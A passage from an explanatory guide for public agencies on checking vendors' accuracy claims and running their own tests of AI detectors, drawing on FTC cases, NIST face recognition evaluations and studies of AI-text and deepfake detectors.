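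The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, and a court entered the agreed order on 5 December. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegations that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that Evolv had not disclosed that it helped NCS4 design the test and remove negative findings. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results.

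It also let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days could not cancel, presumably because they had already had a chance to test the scanner. A school that ran a long but careless pilot could therefore be worse off than a school that ran no pilot.

Evolv disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company says the case concerned past marketing language and the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". It also says it has always encouraged customers to run their own tests. The settlement leaves open how well the scanner works, since no court ruled on it. But an allegation that a weapons scanner does not reliably detect guns and knives is about much more than marketing language.

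One customer, a Utah school district, told KSL that the scanners were an "effective deterrent" and that fewer weapons had come onto campus since it installed them. The drop could have other causes, and, as with the polygraph, a deterrent effect wouldn't show that the scanners detect accurately.

### The New York subway trial

New York's police tested AI-powered weapons scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. They reported 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. CBS News reported that the scanners found 12 knives and no guns.

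A commentary from Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, used the same counts but gave the false positive rate as 90%. The police got 4% by dividing the 118 false alarms by all scans, which gives roughly the false positive rate if nearly everyone scanned was unarmed. The commentary's 90% is the share of the 130 alarms that were false, so precision was about 9%. A passenger deciding whether to accept a scan would care about the 4%, and an officer deciding how to approach someone after an alarm would care about the 9%.

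The published counts cannot show the detection rate because nobody reported how many weapons the scanners missed. Perhaps no riders carried guns, or those who did refused the scan, or the scanners failed to detect them. The police did not say how many riders refused or how many officers each scanner needed. They could have measured the detection rate by sending testers through with disabled weapons. ArcaMax reports that the mayor had already called the pilot "very impressive". Evolv did not respond to reporters' questions about the results.

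### IntelliVision

In December 2024 the FTC announced a proposed order against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software. The company had claimed that its software was free of racial and gender bias and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for the first claim and had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people. An agency that buys face recognition software should ask for error rates for each group of people it serves, because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate for a small group.

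### Why enforcement comes after the sale

The FTC does not approve detectors before vendors sell them. It acts when it has reason to believe that a company has broken the law or is about to. In these cases, it acted after the companies had advertised their products and customers had relied on the claims. Workado's advertising began by November 2022, almost three years before the final order. Evolv's order came more than two years after the Utica stabbing.

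By then, buyers may be unable to afford a replacement. Utica's school district replaced the scanners with metal detectors at the school where the stabbing happened but could not afford to remove them from 12 others, according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. The Evolv settlement included no refunds, and the right to cancel covered only about 237 of the company's 5,323 scanners. Ferguson explains that the FTC used a power in this case that the Supreme Court had limited to forward-looking orders in 2021. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, backed the complaint but opposed even the right to cancel.

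An order also binds only the company it names, and it limits what that company may claim. Other vendors' figures remain unchecked, so an agency has to do its own checking before it buys.

### Documents to demand

The FTC's order against Workado contains a list of records the company must keep, and an agency can ask any vendor for the same things:

- The full test report, with the original plan, any later changes to it and the reasons for the methods. The agency should also ask for tests and complaints that cast doubt on the claim, which Workado must now keep too.
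- A description of the test data that covers where the items came from, how many were of each kind, how the testers kept them separate from the training data, and why they suit the intended use. The agency should add a question about how the testers established ground truth.
- The raw counts of items correctly flagged, missed, wrongly flagged and correctly passed. Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. The agency needs one for each threshold and each important type of item, plus the number of items the testers excluded.

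Raw counts let the agency calculate the detection rate and false positive rate, and estimate precision at its own base rate. They also show when a sample is small, such as the 24 knife walkthroughs behind Evolv's private score. The Evolv case is a reason to request, in addition, any agreement between the vendor and the tester that covers payment, the choice of criteria or the right to edit the report.

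EIN Presswire's *Communities Should Reject Surveillance Products*, an advocacy commentary, argues that communities should not adopt technology that no disinterested party has tested, and criticises Evolv and the licence-plate-camera company Flock for denying IPVM their equipment. A vendor may have reasons to turn away a particular reviewer, but it has much less reason to withhold test records from a paying customer under a confidentiality agreement. An agency that cannot get those records should treat the accuracy claim as unsupported.

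| Common claim | What it can conceal | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| "98% accurate" | Many missed items or many false alarms, depending on the mix in the test | What are the four raw counts? |
| "Trained on a vast range of material" | Poor results on the agency's kind of material | How did it perform on items like ours that were not in the training data? |
| "Detects all weapons" | Types of weapon that the scanner often misses | How many of each type did it miss, at the setting we would use? |
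| "Very few false alarms" | A strict threshold that also misses many real cases | What was the detection rate at that same threshold? |
| "Scored 2.84 out of 3" | A failure on the main task, averaged with easy criteria | What was the score on each criterion, and who chose them? |
| "Independently validated" | A test that the vendor paid for, designed or edited | Who paid, who chose the items, and who could change the report? |
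| "Tested to a government standard" | Poor results in a test that followed an official method | What were the results, and will the tester confirm them? |
| "Works on the latest AI models" | A test on older generators or an older version of the product | Which versions did the testers use, and when? |
| "Customers report almost no errors" | Errors that nobody noticed or reported, a problem that also affects ShotSpotter's figures for gunshot detection | Who checked the items that the tool did not flag? |
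| "An effective deterrent" | An unknown detection rate | What else changed at the same time, and how many test weapons did it catch? |

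## Designing a test the buyer controls

Even complete vendor records only cover how a detector performed on someone else's test items. To find out how it performs on the agency's own material, an agency has to run a test in which the vendor chooses neither the items nor the pass mark. Most of the work is planning, and the arithmetic is simple. For example, a hypothetical licensing office receives 40,000 application photos a year by upload and wants to detect those generated or altered with AI.

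### Start from the decision

The office first writes down what staff will do with each result. Suppose a clerk asks each flagged applicant to come to the counter with identification. A false alarm then makes an honest person take an unnecessary trip, and a missed fake may let a licence go to the wrong person. If the office automatically refused flagged applicants instead, it would need a much lower false positive rate. The written plan also determines whether to count errors per photo or per applicant. If each applicant uploads three photos and a flag on any one triggers a visit, a false positive rate of 1% per photo becomes nearly 3% per applicant, assuming the errors are unrelated.

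The office then sets the error rates it can tolerate, before anyone has seen a result. Nearly all its photos are genuine, so a false positive rate of 1% means about 400 unnecessary visits a year. If counter staff can handle 400, the limit is 1%. To set the detection rate, the office should measure how many fakes its clerks already catch, which it can do by giving them the same test photos. If they spot half the fakes by eye, a detector that catches 55% may not be worth buying.

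People who have spent months on a purchase can easily persuade themselves that 1.6% is close enough to 1%. The written plan should state the limits, the number of items, how the office will calculate the results and what it will do if they are unclear. Someone outside the project should keep a dated copy.

### Collect items with known answers

A random sample of last year's uploads shows the mix of phones, lighting and blur that the detector will have to handle. But those uploads can't be used as the test's genuine photos, because some may be undetected fakes. The office could instead ask visitors at the counter to take a photo with their own phones and upload it while a clerk watches. Portraits that staff take with a good camera would also be certain to be genuine, but they would be easier for the detector than the photos people usually upload.

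Real uploads contain too few fakes for a useful test. If one upload in 200 is fake, a random sample of 1,000 contains about five. Testers therefore make their own fakes with software that applicants could get. The test then has a much higher share of fakes than the office's real work, so testers should calculate precision using the office's likely base rate.

The items also need to be unrelated to each other. The office learns much less from ten photos each of 30 people than from one photo each of 300 people, because a detector that misreads one person's face or phone may repeat the mistake in all ten photos.

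For some tools, the correct label for a test item is a matter of judgement, such as whether a request to a chatbot is dangerous. Two people should label each item separately and a third should settle disagreements, all without seeing the tool's output.

Labelling mistakes matter more as tools improve. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested software that searches for a face among photos of 12 million people. With one recent photo of each person on file, NEC's algorithm missed 0.25% of the people it should have found and Microsoft's missed 0.21%. Some of these misses involved people who had aged or had facial injuries, which police software has to cope with. Others came from clerical errors in the identity labels, side views in a test of frontal photos, or pictures of objects that were not faces. Without the mislabelled and unsuitable images, NEC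 missed 0.08% and Microsoft 0.09%, which put NEC ahead.

Grother and colleagues published both sets of figures, and an agency that corrects its test set after seeing results should do the same. It should also recheck items that the tool got right, because rechecking only the errors can raise the score but never lower it.

### Keep the test set from the vendor

A vendor that has the test items can train its product on them. The vendor needs to see a few examples of the file format, but these should not come from the test set. The safest arrangement is to run the software on the agency's own computers, with no connection to the vendor.

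Many detectors run only on the vendor's servers, so every test photo goes to the vendor. The office can still withhold the answers and submit the photos through an ordinary account, if the people in them have agreed and the law allows it. It should assume that the vendor keeps those photos. It can hold back half the collection to test later versions.

A vendor that submits a revised version every week and sees each score can also tune its product to those particular test items. Partly for this reason, NIST limits developers of face recognition software to one algorithm every four months, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019).

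### Fix the settings and run the test blind

The office records the software version, settings and threshold, and nobody changes them until the test is over. It can't reuse another product's threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that each face recognition developer uses its own scale, and that the same score can mean something different after an update. A score of 0.9 also does not mean a 90% chance of a match.

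If the office has to choose the threshold itself, it should use photos that aren't in the test set. Trying 50 thresholds on the test photos and keeping the best one partly fits the threshold to chance features of those photos, so the detector will probably do worse on new ones.

The person running the detector should not know which photos are fake, as in Thailand's blind test of the GT200. An operator who knows the answers may crop one photo more carefully or rerun another that gave a wrong result. A colleague should hold the answers until the office has saved every output. The office should also handle genuine and fake photos the same way. If all the genuine photos come straight from phones and all the fakes are exported from a laptop, the detector may only be distinguishing between two file types.

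### Count inconclusive and refused items

Detectors sometimes return "inconclusive", reject an image as too blurred, or crash. Suppose the office tests 200 fakes and 800 genuine photos. The detector flags 150 fakes, passes 10 and gives no answer on 40. It flags 8 genuine photos, passes 700 and gives no answer on 92. The office can get very different scores from these results, depending on how it counts the missing answers.

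| Treatment of the 132 inconclusive results | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 94% | 1.1% | 98% |
| Count them all as correct | 95% | 1.0% | 98% |
| Count them all as wrong | 75% | 12.5% | 85% |
| Treat them all as passes | 75% | 1.0% | 94% |
| Treat them all as flags | 95% | 12.5% | 89% |

No office could achieve the figures in the second row, because staff would have to stop the inconclusive fakes and accept the inconclusive genuine photos without knowing which are which. The last two rows describe rules that staff could follow, so the office should use the row that matches its written decision. If clerks will examine every inconclusive photo instead, the office should report how many there are, and it would also need to test the clerks. At the rate in this test, clerks would examine about 4,600 genuine photos a year.

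NIST requires face recognition software to produce an output for every image, even when it cannot find a face, so a developer cannot leave out the difficult photos.

### How many items the test needs

Suppose the detector raises no false alarms on 300 genuine photos. Its false positive rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, each photo would have a 99% chance of passing, and the chance of all 300 passing would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so the office can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%.

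A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of items. Showing a rate of at most 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 genuine items with no false alarms. If any false alarms occur, the office needs more items to support the same claim.

| False alarms in the test | Genuine items needed to show at most 1% | Genuine items needed to show at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
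| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |
| 4 | 915 | 9,150 |

The office must choose a row before the test. If it starts with 300 photos, sees a false alarm and keeps adding photos until the result looks acceptable, it gives a bad tool several chances to pass.

Small tests also reject good tools. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.25%, well inside the limit, would raise at least one false alarm more than half the time in a test of 300 photos. If the office tests 1,000 photos and accepts up to four false alarms, the same detector would pass about 89% of the time.

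Ten false alarms in 1,000 give a measured rate of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The true rate might be well within the office's limit or nearly double it. A detector passes only if the upper end of the interval is below the limit, so with this result the office should either test further or refuse the detector. The plan should state this rule before testing begins. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items.

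The same reasoning applies to fakes. If the detector catches 180 of 200, its measured detection rate is 90% and the interval is about 85% to 94%. That is precise enough for many decisions if the 200 fakes resemble those the office will receive.

These intervals account only for chance in which items were drawn. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* announced a statistical guide that distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A buyer nearly always wants the second, because it will use the tool on new items. The second has a wider interval, so a difference between two tools that is clear on the test set may be uncertain for the work the set represents.

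NIST also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. This distinction matters for detectors built on language models, which may give different answers when tested on the same item twice. Running each item several times measures that inconsistency and makes the estimate more precise. But testing 100 photos ten times each doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 100 photos.

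### Report by subgroup and condition

The office should report results separately for the groups of people it serves and for conditions such as poor light or old phones. It should choose these groups in advance, because if it looks at enough of them, the tool will probably seem to perform badly on one by chance.

A face recognition system usually applies one threshold to everyone, but its error rates at that threshold may differ by sex and ethnicity, and the differences can be large. In one result that NIST highlights, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The gallery that the software searched held more than three times as many East Asian women, so the software had more chances to match them falsely, but that probably explains only a small part of the difference.

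A subgroup of 50 genuine photos is too small to show that a detector meets the office's 1% limit on false alarms. If the detector flags none of them, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. If it flags one, the measured rate is 2%, with an interval from almost zero to about 11%. A detector that wrongly flags 4% of a group would still get through 50 photos without a false alarm about one time in eight.

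Showing that a group's rate is at most 1% takes about 300 genuine photos from that group, however small its share of applicants. The office should therefore recruit extra people from small groups. If it can't recruit enough people from a group, it should publish the interval for that group and say that the result is unclear.

### Comparing two tools

Both tools should process the same items, because otherwise one might get an easier set. Suppose tool A raises 30 false alarms on 1,000 genuine photos and tool B raises 18. The separate intervals for their false alarm rates overlap (about 2.0% to 4.3% for A and 1.1% to 2.8% for B), so the difference might seem to be due to chance.

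The office learns more from the photos on which the tools disagree. Say both tools wrongly flagged 12 photos, only A wrongly flagged another 18, and only B another 6. If the tools were equally good, each of the 24 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen only about 2% of the time, so tool B probably raises fewer false alarms. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would happen by chance more than half the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test, and free software can do it.

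Tool B may only have a stricter threshold, so the office also has to compare how many fakes each tool catches. NIST avoids this problem by setting a separate threshold for each algorithm. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* explains that NIST holds wrong identifications to 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the gallery, then compares how often the algorithms miss people who are in it.

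### Who should run the test

The agency's own staff know the work and can often use real records without sending them elsewhere. An internal audit office or another department should run the test and report the results, rather than the project team.

A contracted laboratory has equipment and experience, but it may also want work from the vendor. The agency should pay for the test, own the results and ask whether the vendor is one of the laboratory's clients. A university may offer statistical skill at a lower price, though it will probably work more slowly and want to publish. The agency should also ask about the university's funding, since the centre that let Evolv edit its report was part of a university.

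A government testing body can have more authority and may have access to sensitive material, but it sets its own priorities. A shared standing test, which many vendors enter and many buyers consult, costs each buyer almost nothing. It allows fair comparisons between products but doesn't reproduce any one buyer's conditions.

NIST is trying to combine a shared test with buyers' own data. In its AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) launched in July, an organisation can submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, so developers can't train on it. The organisation then receives measurements of how leading models perform. But the programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST will accept very few additions in the first phase. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will first concentrate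 on large models that handle images and text, so an agency buying a gunshot detector will need another test for now.

### NIST's face recognition evaluation

The best-established shared test is NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, formerly called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (NIST, *Face Technology Evaluations*, 2016). One part tests whether software can tell if two photos show the same person. Another tests whether it can find a face in a gallery, which is harder because the software has to reject every wrong person in it.

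Developers can enter for free by signing an agreement and sending compiled software. NIST runs the software on its own computers without seeing how it works, and does not train or adjust it. NIST first checks that the software gives the same outputs as it did for the developer. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

The photos stay at NIST. In the 2019 gallery tests, the main collection held 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. One smaller collection came from the internet, so developers might have seen some of its images, but they did not know which ones NIST had chosen.

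Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), the agency publishes every result with the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software, so it can't hide a bad result. Buyers can look up a named company's error rates, including rates for different groups of people and kinds of image, which they can't do for the Department of Homeland Security's identity-checking rally.

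A good NIST result may not apply to the product a local buyer is offered, because developers can submit software that is not on sale. The buyer should ask the vendor to confirm in writing which tested version its product contains. NIST also requires companies that cite their results to say that the results are not an endorsement.

Image conditions often matter more than an algorithm's rank. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) lists ten algorithms that failed to match either 0.20% or 0.21% of genuine pairs of police mugshots. On 40,000 photos a year, that difference is four people. One of the joint leaders, from TrueSight Laboratories, failed on 0.20% of the mugshot pairs but on 3.73% of pairs comparing kiosk images with border photos. If the licensing office's uploads resembled kiosk images more than mugshots, about 1,400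 more genuine applicants a year would fail to match.

Vendors advertise their best category. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved "top performance" in NIST's gallery searches. The algorithm ranked first on frontal mugshots, but according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*, it ranked 26th when searching with side views, missing 7.5% of the people it should have found. A police force with side-on camera footage should look at the side-view result.

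The buyer's gallery will also differ from NIST's in size and in the people it contains. NIST warns that its table of false positives by group does not generalise to other galleries. The 2019 evaluation did not cover live systems that people interact with, such as automated border gates, or how accurately human examiners compare faces. Only a field trial can show how staff respond to alerts.

From 30 November 2026, a new developer can enter NIST's gallery search test only if its software misses at most 2.5% of genuine pairs in a two-photo test, at a false match rate of one in a million. About three in ten algorithms with a published result miss that mark, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. If a vendor advertises that it has met NIST's accuracy requirement, this shows only that it qualified for a harder test. NIST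 is also adding photos from more kinds of camera, of more varied quality and with longer gaps between them, so buyers should not compare old scores directly with new ones.

### NIST's newer guidance on AI evaluation

Most other detectors have no comparable standing test, and general guidance is still developing. In January 2026 NIST published a draft on testing language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that software can score automatically. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the test, and analyse and report the results. NIST expects the draft to help people who buy AI, but accepts that benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

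NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, issued similar guidance in July. It helps evaluators choose an existing test and record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. But the guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, and the licensing office would need help with both.

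NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments around their own objectives, with a worked example. It covers many kinds of AI, including the statistical models found in older detectors. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026, so a buyer can use it for planning but should not treat it as a settled standard. Each organisation chooses its own tests and limits, so a vendor's claim to have followed the framework would not show that its product works.

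### What a small agency can do cheaply

A small office may not be able to collect 1,000 photos, but it can often rule out a bad tool with far fewer. Suppose it tests 100 genuine photos and gets five false alarms. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1% would produce five or more in fewer than one in 200 such tests, so the office can reject a tool claimed to have that rate. If the detector catches only 15 of 30 varied fakes, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 31% to 69%, which contradicts a claim that it catches 98% of such fakes.

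A good result from such a small test proves much less. A tool that raises no false alarms in 100 photos could still have a false alarm rate of 3%, which would mean 1,200 unnecessary visits a year at the licensing office. The small test is therefore best as a first stage, before the office pays for a larger one.

Buyers can first use published results from ongoing tests to narrow the list of products. Their own test then requires a trial account, a spreadsheet and two colleagues, one to run the detector and one to hold the answers.

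Several small agencies can also share the work. If ten licensing offices each collect 100 genuine photos in the same way, together they have 1,000, which none could collect alone. They should agree on the limits and the threshold beforehand and record which office supplied each photo. If seven of eight false alarms come from one office, that office may have an unusual camera or a different mix of applicants, and it should test more of its own photos before it relies on the shared result.

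## Testing detectors of AI-made text, images, audio and video

Most published tests of detectors for AI-made content are small and recent, and their results seem to contradict each other. One 2025 study measured error rates close to zero for a text detector, while another found that a different detector classified only 14% of texts correctly. Both results can be true, because the studies used different products, texts and thresholds.

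### How the detectors work

A language model writes by predicting which words could come next and usually picking one of the more likely ones, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. One kind of text detector therefore feeds a passage to a language model, measures how predictable each word was, and flags the passage if nearly every word was predictable. But people also write predictably at times, for example in official notices or in a second language.

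The other kind is a trained classifier. Its developer collects texts by people and by AI models, then trains a model on them to tell the two apart. A classifier can pick up patterns of phrasing that a predictability score misses, but it learns only from its training data. Workado's classifier, which was trained on research abstracts, did much worse on other kinds of text.

Most detectors of AI-made images, audio and video are trained classifiers too. Many image generators build a small version of a picture and then enlarge it, which leaves faint regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. Face-swapping software changes only part of a genuine photo and leaves different traces. A detector trained on one kind of trace may not recognise another, as Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues explain in *VendorBench-100* (2026).

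Provenance records such as Content Credentials attach a signed history to a file, and watermarks such as SynthID hide a signal in a generator's output, but neither helps with content that has no record or watermark.

### Why they age

People keep releasing new generators after a detector has been trained. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested three detectors from a research programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One, designed for an older type of image generator, missed more than 99% of fake political images from social media. It was built to detect traces that most of these fakes probably didn't contain, and Lin and colleagues do not think it was badly designed.

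Compressing or shrinking an image can also erase the patterns a detector needs. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and shrinking blends neighbouring pixels together. A passport office's detector might therefore do well on one applicant's original file but badly on another's copy that has passed through a messaging app.

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, measured both effects, though they work for BitMind, the company whose detector they tested. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. On one collection of images, BitMind's AUC was 94% for the originals, 86% after JPEG compression and 80% after shrinking. On images from generators that an older version had not been trained on,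 that version's AUC was 84% and a newer version's was 90%.

BitMind sells a detector that it updates continually, so it gains from showing that older versions fall behind. Lin and colleagues found that compressing their political images further barely affected most detectors, possibly because social networks had already compressed the images. A buyer should therefore test a detector on files in the condition they will arrive in, and include fakes from generators released since the vendor last updated the product.

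### The Chicago audit of text detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested the commercial detectors Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero and the open model RoBERTa. Both researchers are at the University of Chicago. The university and a Google research programme funded their work, and they declare no conflicts of interest.

The researchers collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, to be confident that no modern chatbot was involved. The passages included novel excerpts averaging about 970 words, product reviews averaging about 80 words, CVs, news articles, blog posts and restaurant reviews. Four language models then each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length.

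Jabarian and Imas based their headline results on each detector's best threshold for each genre, which they found using the test passages. A customer could not have known these thresholds in advance. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Jabarian and Imas also reported error rates at fixed thresholds, which are closer to what a customer would get.

| Detector | Human passages flagged, best thresholds | AI passages missed, best thresholds | Human passages flagged, threshold 0.5 | AI passages missed, threshold 0.5 |
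|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

The ranges at the best thresholds reflect differences between genres and, for missed passages, also between language models. The ranges at a threshold of 0.5 reflect only differences between language models.

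The choice of threshold mattered most for OriginalityAI. At 0.5 it flagged almost no human writing but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. Many of these misses probably come from the novels, which made up half the collection. OriginalityAI gave many AI-written novel excerpts such low scores that its best threshold for novels was only 0.003.

At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, so its false positive rate on similar writing is probably below about 0.15%. GPTZero missed slightly fewer AI passages than Pangram from three of the four language models, but it flagged about 14 human ones. RoBERTa, which was trained on the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, flagged nearly everything, so its low rate of missed passages at 0.5 is not evidence that it can tell AI text from human text.

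Very short texts were harder to classify. Jabarian and Imas ran a separate test on passages of fewer than 50 words, about 160 by people and 160 by each language model. Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of human passages, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Pangram missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4 and GPTZero missed 44%, but these percentages are consistent with a group of only nine passages, of which Pangram would have missed two and GPTZero four. Jabarian and Imas left OriginalityAI out of this comparison because it rejected some of the short texts.

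The researchers also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, one of several "humanizer" services that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most groups. OriginalityAI missed about 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts and missed few short ones. Pupils can buy such a service to cheat, so a school should include humanized text in any test of a detector.

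The audit is good evidence about unedited AI writing from 2025 but weaker evidence about schoolwork. It included no student essays, and all four language models it used are now more than a year old. It also did not cover texts that a person drafted and a chatbot polished, which are probably common in schools. Jabarian and Imas expect the results to change as detectors, language models and humanizers develop. They recommend regular public audits, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

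### The policy cap

When one detector makes fewer false accusations and another misses fewer AI texts, it is unclear which is better. For a fairer comparison, Jabarian and Imas also propose setting one of these error rates to the same level for every detector and comparing the other, as NIST does with face recognition software.

Without looking at any product, the agency sets a policy cap, which is the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. A tester then adjusts each detector's threshold until its false positive rate on a sample of human texts is at or below the cap, and compares how many AI texts each detector misses at its threshold.

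Suppose a school system checks 10,000 essays a year, 200 of them AI-written, and allows a detector to wrongly flag at most 0.5% of the human-written essays. A detector at that cap will wrongly flag about 49 essays. If one detector at the cap catches 190 of the AI-written essays and another catches 120, the first is better because both wrongly flag the same number. If 49 false accusations are too many, the school system should lower the cap and compare the detectors again.

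In the Chicago audit, Pangram was the only detector that met a false positive cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. OriginalityAI and GPTZero did much better at a cap of 1%. RoBERTa missed most AI passages even at the loosest cap.

Jabarian and Imas also tried capping the false-flag rate at 0.01%, and Pangram still missed only about 1% of the passages from most language models. But with 1,992 human passages, that cap means no false flags. Showing that a detector's true rate is that low would take about 30,000 human passages. The passages used to set the threshold should be separate from those used to test the detector.

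A cap can also limit the share of AI-made items a detector misses. A newspaper editor who only wants to know which articles to read more closely could set such a cap and then choose the detector that meets it with the fewest false alarms.

### Why another study found accuracies as low as 14%

Wakjira, Tijani and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors in *Can We Trust AI Content Detection Tools for Critical Decision-Making?* (*Information*) and found accuracies from 14.3% for ZeroGPT.com to 71.4% for Brandwell. They concluded that such tools are too unreliable for decisions about academic discipline or hiring. The Chicago audit covered none of these six detectors, so the two studies do not disagree about any particular detector.

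The test contained only 35 texts, 32 of them written by people. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 91%, well above all six detectors, so accuracy in this study mostly depends on how often a tool wrongly flags human writing. ZeroGPT.com flagged 27 of the 32 human texts, or 84%. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 68% to 93%, so ZeroGPT.com clearly has a serious problem with this kind of writing.

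The human texts were mostly university web pages, research abstracts and journal pages, with some news articles and Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Formal writing is often predictable, and a language model may have nearly memorized a famous text, which makes it look even more predictable. Five of the six detectors flagged the abstract of a well-known research paper published before ChatGPT. A detector that fails on these texts could do better on pupils' essays, but a government department that wants to check formal reports should take the result seriously.

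Wakjira and colleagues established ground truth less carefully than Jabarian and Imas. They assumed that people had written the university pages because universities review such pages carefully. But they downloaded many of the pages in October 2024, when staff could already have been using chatbots to write them. The older research abstracts do not have this problem.

A buyer can learn almost nothing about detection rates from the study, because only three of its texts were AI-made and a detector could score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% on them. Those three also differed from the ordinary chatbot essays that teachers are most likely to see. Wakjira and colleagues asked ChatGPT for meaningless text, text with deliberate grammatical errors, and a rewrite of something a person had written.

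Brandwell's 71.4% accuracy also depends on counting its "Hard to Tell" labels for six of the human texts as correct. If they count as wrong, its accuracy falls to about 51%.

In one experiment, Wakjira and colleagues deleted a single word from a Stanford news article, and ZeroGPT.com's verdict changed from 70% AI-generated to 100% human. An agency buying a detector can easily repeat this test by making similar small edits to a few of its own texts. If the verdicts change this much, the agency should not use the detector to accuse anyone.

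### Writers whose first language is not English

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reported that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays from the TOEFL English exam as AI-written. The same detectors rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%, apparently because limited vocabulary had made the detectors more likely to flag an essay.

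Later tests suggest that developers can avoid this bias. Jiang, Hao and colleagues at ETS, which runs TOEFL, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. In 2024 they reported that these detectors were almost always right and showed no bias against non-native speakers. But the training essays came from the same exam as the test essays, and many non-native speakers take that exam. Pangram's staff also reported in a 2024 paper that the company's product showed no such bias.

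The 61% figure therefore no longer describes all detectors, but the newer results do not show that products these researchers left out avoid the problem. The Chicago audit reports no separate results for non-native writers. A school with many pupils learning English should test a detector on essays such pupils wrote under supervision.

### Deepfakes from social media

Detectors of fake images and video scored very well on collections that researchers made in laboratories. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues then tested detectors on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of the leading open detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial products did better, but none reached 90% accuracy.

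Those results are now out of date because both generators and detectors have changed. They are also hard to apply to a purchase, because an AUC summarises performance across all thresholds and a buyer has to use one. Miyachi and Uys report that BitMind's own product had an AUC of 82% on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos, slightly above the best earlier commercial result of 79%. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 24% of the fake videos.

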